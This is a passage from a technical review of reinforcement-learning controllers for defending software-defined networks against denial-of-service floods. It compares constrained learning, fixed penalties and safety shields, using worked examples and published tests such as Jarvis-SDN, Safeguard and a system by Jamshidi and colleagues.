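Mudgerikar and Bertino report that Jarvis detected all 214 security violations in a set they built from earlier work. It also distinguished 99.2% of benign anomalies and malfunctions from real violations. The second result is more informative, because a system that rejects anything unfamiliar should catch most violations but may also reject much harmless behaviour.

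In the Jarvis-SDN paper, Mudgerikar and colleagues argue that the approach doesn't carry over to network flows. Networks carry so many applications that an accurate baseline of benign behaviour is hard to build, and a detector that looks for deviations from it will raise many false alarms. A new video service or a sudden crowd of legitimate visitors would also deviate from the baseline.

Second, a network has too many states for any learning phase to cover more than a tiny fraction of them. A home with ten on-off devices has 1,024 combinations. But if a controller sorted each of a flow's four traffic counts into ten levels, one flow would have 10,000 states and four flows together would have 10¹⁶.

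Jarvis-SDN therefore has no list of forbidden actions, although the paper's title calls it "security-constrained". Mudgerikar and colleagues left direct restrictions on the controller's exploration to future work.

### Constrained learning

Constrained learning keeps throughput as the goal and adds a limit on average harm:

maximise J(π) subject to H(π) ≤ ε

Here π is the policy, J its expected throughput, H its expected harm and ε the most harm that the operator will accept. The usual way to solve this is to combine the two in a Lagrangian:

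L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ [H(π) − ε], with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of harm. The controller looks for the policy that makes L largest at the current price, and the training procedure then adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η [H(π) − ε])

The step size η sets how fast the weight λ changes. λ rises when harm exceeds the bound ε, which penalises harmful policies more, and falls when harm is below the bound. The operator chooses ε, which has a practical meaning, and training finds λ.

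*Applications of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Future Internet* (2021), a survey, describes router throttling as a problem of this kind, where the goal is to maximise legitimate traffic while keeping total traffic within the server's limit. *Secure Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Resource Allocation in Wireless MEC Networks* (2023) uses a constrained formulation to allocate processing power at the edge of a mobile network, where the capacity the controller commits at one moment affects the probability of denial of service later.

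#### A worked example

Suppose harm means users' traffic dropped, and the operator accepts an average of 0.1 Mbit/s. With drop steps of 10%, only two actions in the 8 Mbit/s example are worth considering:

- Cutting the flood by 20% and passing all user traffic delivers 7.8 Mbit/s and does no harm.
- Cutting the flood by 10% and the users by 13% delivers 8 Mbit/s and does 0.4 of harm.

The two actions score equally when 8 − 0.4λ = 7.8, which gives λ = 0.5. The controller chooses the harmful action when λ is lower and the harmless one when it is higher. To use up exactly the permitted harm, it would take the harmful action in one second out of four, delivering 7.85 Mbit/s on average. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (2024) applies the general result behind this example to a different security problem, where an optimal strategy is a random mixture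 of two fixed ones.

| Method | Setting | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | No user traffic dropped | 7.8 Mbit/s, no harm |
| Bound on the average | ε = 0.1 | 7.85 Mbit/s, users lose 13% in one second out of four |
| Fixed penalty weight | λ = 0.4 | 8 Mbit/s, users lose 13% all the time |
| Fixed penalty weight | λ = 0.6 | 7.8 Mbit/s, no harm |

With a fixed weight, a small change can switch the controller from one behaviour to the other, and the designer has no direct control over how much harm results. Jarvis-SDN's security weight δ has this drawback. A bound on the average avoids it but takes time to work. With η at 0.01 and one update per second, λ would take nearly three minutes to climb from 0 to 0.5, even if the controller always chose the best action for the current λ. Users would lose traffic throughout, and many floods would end soon afterwards.

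#### What the average can hide

The period over which the operator averages harm also matters. Suppose the controller cuts users' traffic by 1 Mbit/s during a ten-minute flood and does no harm for the rest of the day. The daily average is then about 0.007 Mbit/s, far below the bound of 0.1, so the constraint would never take effect and the controller could let the whole flood through. The operator could instead average only over periods of attack, but would then need to detect when an attack had begun.

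*Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey of learned control in mobile networks, distinguishes limits on totals over a time window from limits on every step. A shield can enforce a per-step limit, which would catch the ten-minute flood. Jamshidi and colleagues, who studied attacks on networks of internet-connected devices, choose penalties with the worst outcomes in mind rather than the average, but their learning algorithm doesn't optimise the worst cases directly.

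All of these methods need to measure harm. If the operator can't tell users' packets from the attacker's, a constraint on harm has the same labelling problem as a reward for legitimate traffic.

### Network shields and flood tests

Researchers developed several of these methods for purposes other than stopping floods. *SafeSlice* aims to meet service agreements, and *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* enforces operators' limits and service quality in mobile networks. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Controller Synchronization in Distributed SDN* (Panitsas, Mudvari and Tassiulas, 2024) tries to keep delay below a threshold for virtual-reality applications. These methods might transfer to flood defence, but that remains a proposal.

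#### Safeguard: protecting known customers

*Safeguard* (Lyu, Yu and Catudal, 2026) tested a fixed rule on flood traffic. The rule is meant to protect legitimate hosts from an automatic blocking system that blocks too much. The test network had four computers connected to one switch. Two attacked at a combined 30 to 50 Mbit/s, while the other two kept up ordinary TCP connections.

The researchers had planned to use a machine-learning classifier but couldn't get a suitable one working, so they used deliberately strict fixed rules instead. The rules blocked any host that sent a rapid series of connection requests, contacted more than three ports, or contacted more than two destinations. The safeguard exempted any host that had connected to one known-good port on the server. It kept a legitimate host connected that the system otherwise blocked.

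The test shows that a simple exception can override an automatic decision, but it doesn't measure how often the rule helps or how much attack traffic it lets through. As the researchers describe the exemption, an attacker could probably also qualify by making one connection to the approved port. They suggest certificates or tickets as a more careful way to recognise trusted hosts.

#### When the defence overloads the controller

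The system by Jamshidi and colleagues, published in April 2026, has had a more extensive test. It addresses the backlog of defensive rules that can build up at a central controller during an attack. The learning agent at each switch chooses among six actions, and the researchers give each one a coefficient for how much it depends on the controller:

| Action | Dependence on the controller |
|---|---|
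| Allow the traffic | 0 |
| Raise an alert | 0.05 |
| Copy the traffic to a monitor | 0.15 |
| Limit its rate | 0.35 |
| Drop the flow | 0.65 |
| Quarantine it | 0.90 |

A safety filter checks each proposed action against limits on the controller's backlog, rule installations and space in the switches' flow tables. If the action would exceed a limit, the filter substitutes the closest permitted action, according to a hand-designed measure of how much two actions differ. In one recorded run, the backlog reached 41 requests during a burst of traffic. The filter then ruled out dropping flows and substituted rate limits, and the backlog fell to 39.

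The filter works like a post-posed shield, but its rule protects the controller. Under heavy load, it may prevent an agent from blocking a real attacker. That can be the right choice if blocking the attacker would delay every other defensive rule, though some users may get worse service in the meantime.

Jamshidi and colleagues tested the system against sudden floods, slow attacks and attacks that imitated ordinary bursts, using one workstation to emulate the whole network. They scored detection with macro-F1, which balances missed attacks against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The abstract reports a 9.1% improvement over the same learning method without constraints, but the detailed results give 0.785 against 0.773 for that method, an improvement of about 1.6%.

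The benefit to stability was larger. The language models that periodically revise the system's limits proposed 25 changes, and 11 passed automatic tests. Seven of the 14 rejected changes broke a hard safety condition. The accepted changes reduced the controller's load by 27.3% and disruption to legitimate traffic by 5.9%.

Even so, average disruption was 28.9. The researchers define disruption as the fraction of benign traffic affected by the defence, so if the figure is a percentage, more than a quarter of that traffic was affected. Disruption was higher in the episodes with better detection (30.0) than in those with the worst (26.9).

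The researchers state that their tests do not guarantee safety under other conditions, and they suggest constrained learning and formal verification as future work. Their filter reduced overload in emulated attacks, but it lacks the kind of proof that Alshiekh and colleagues provide. Alshiekh and colleagues ran their experiments on games, a simulated car and a water tank, none of which involved a denial-of-service flood.
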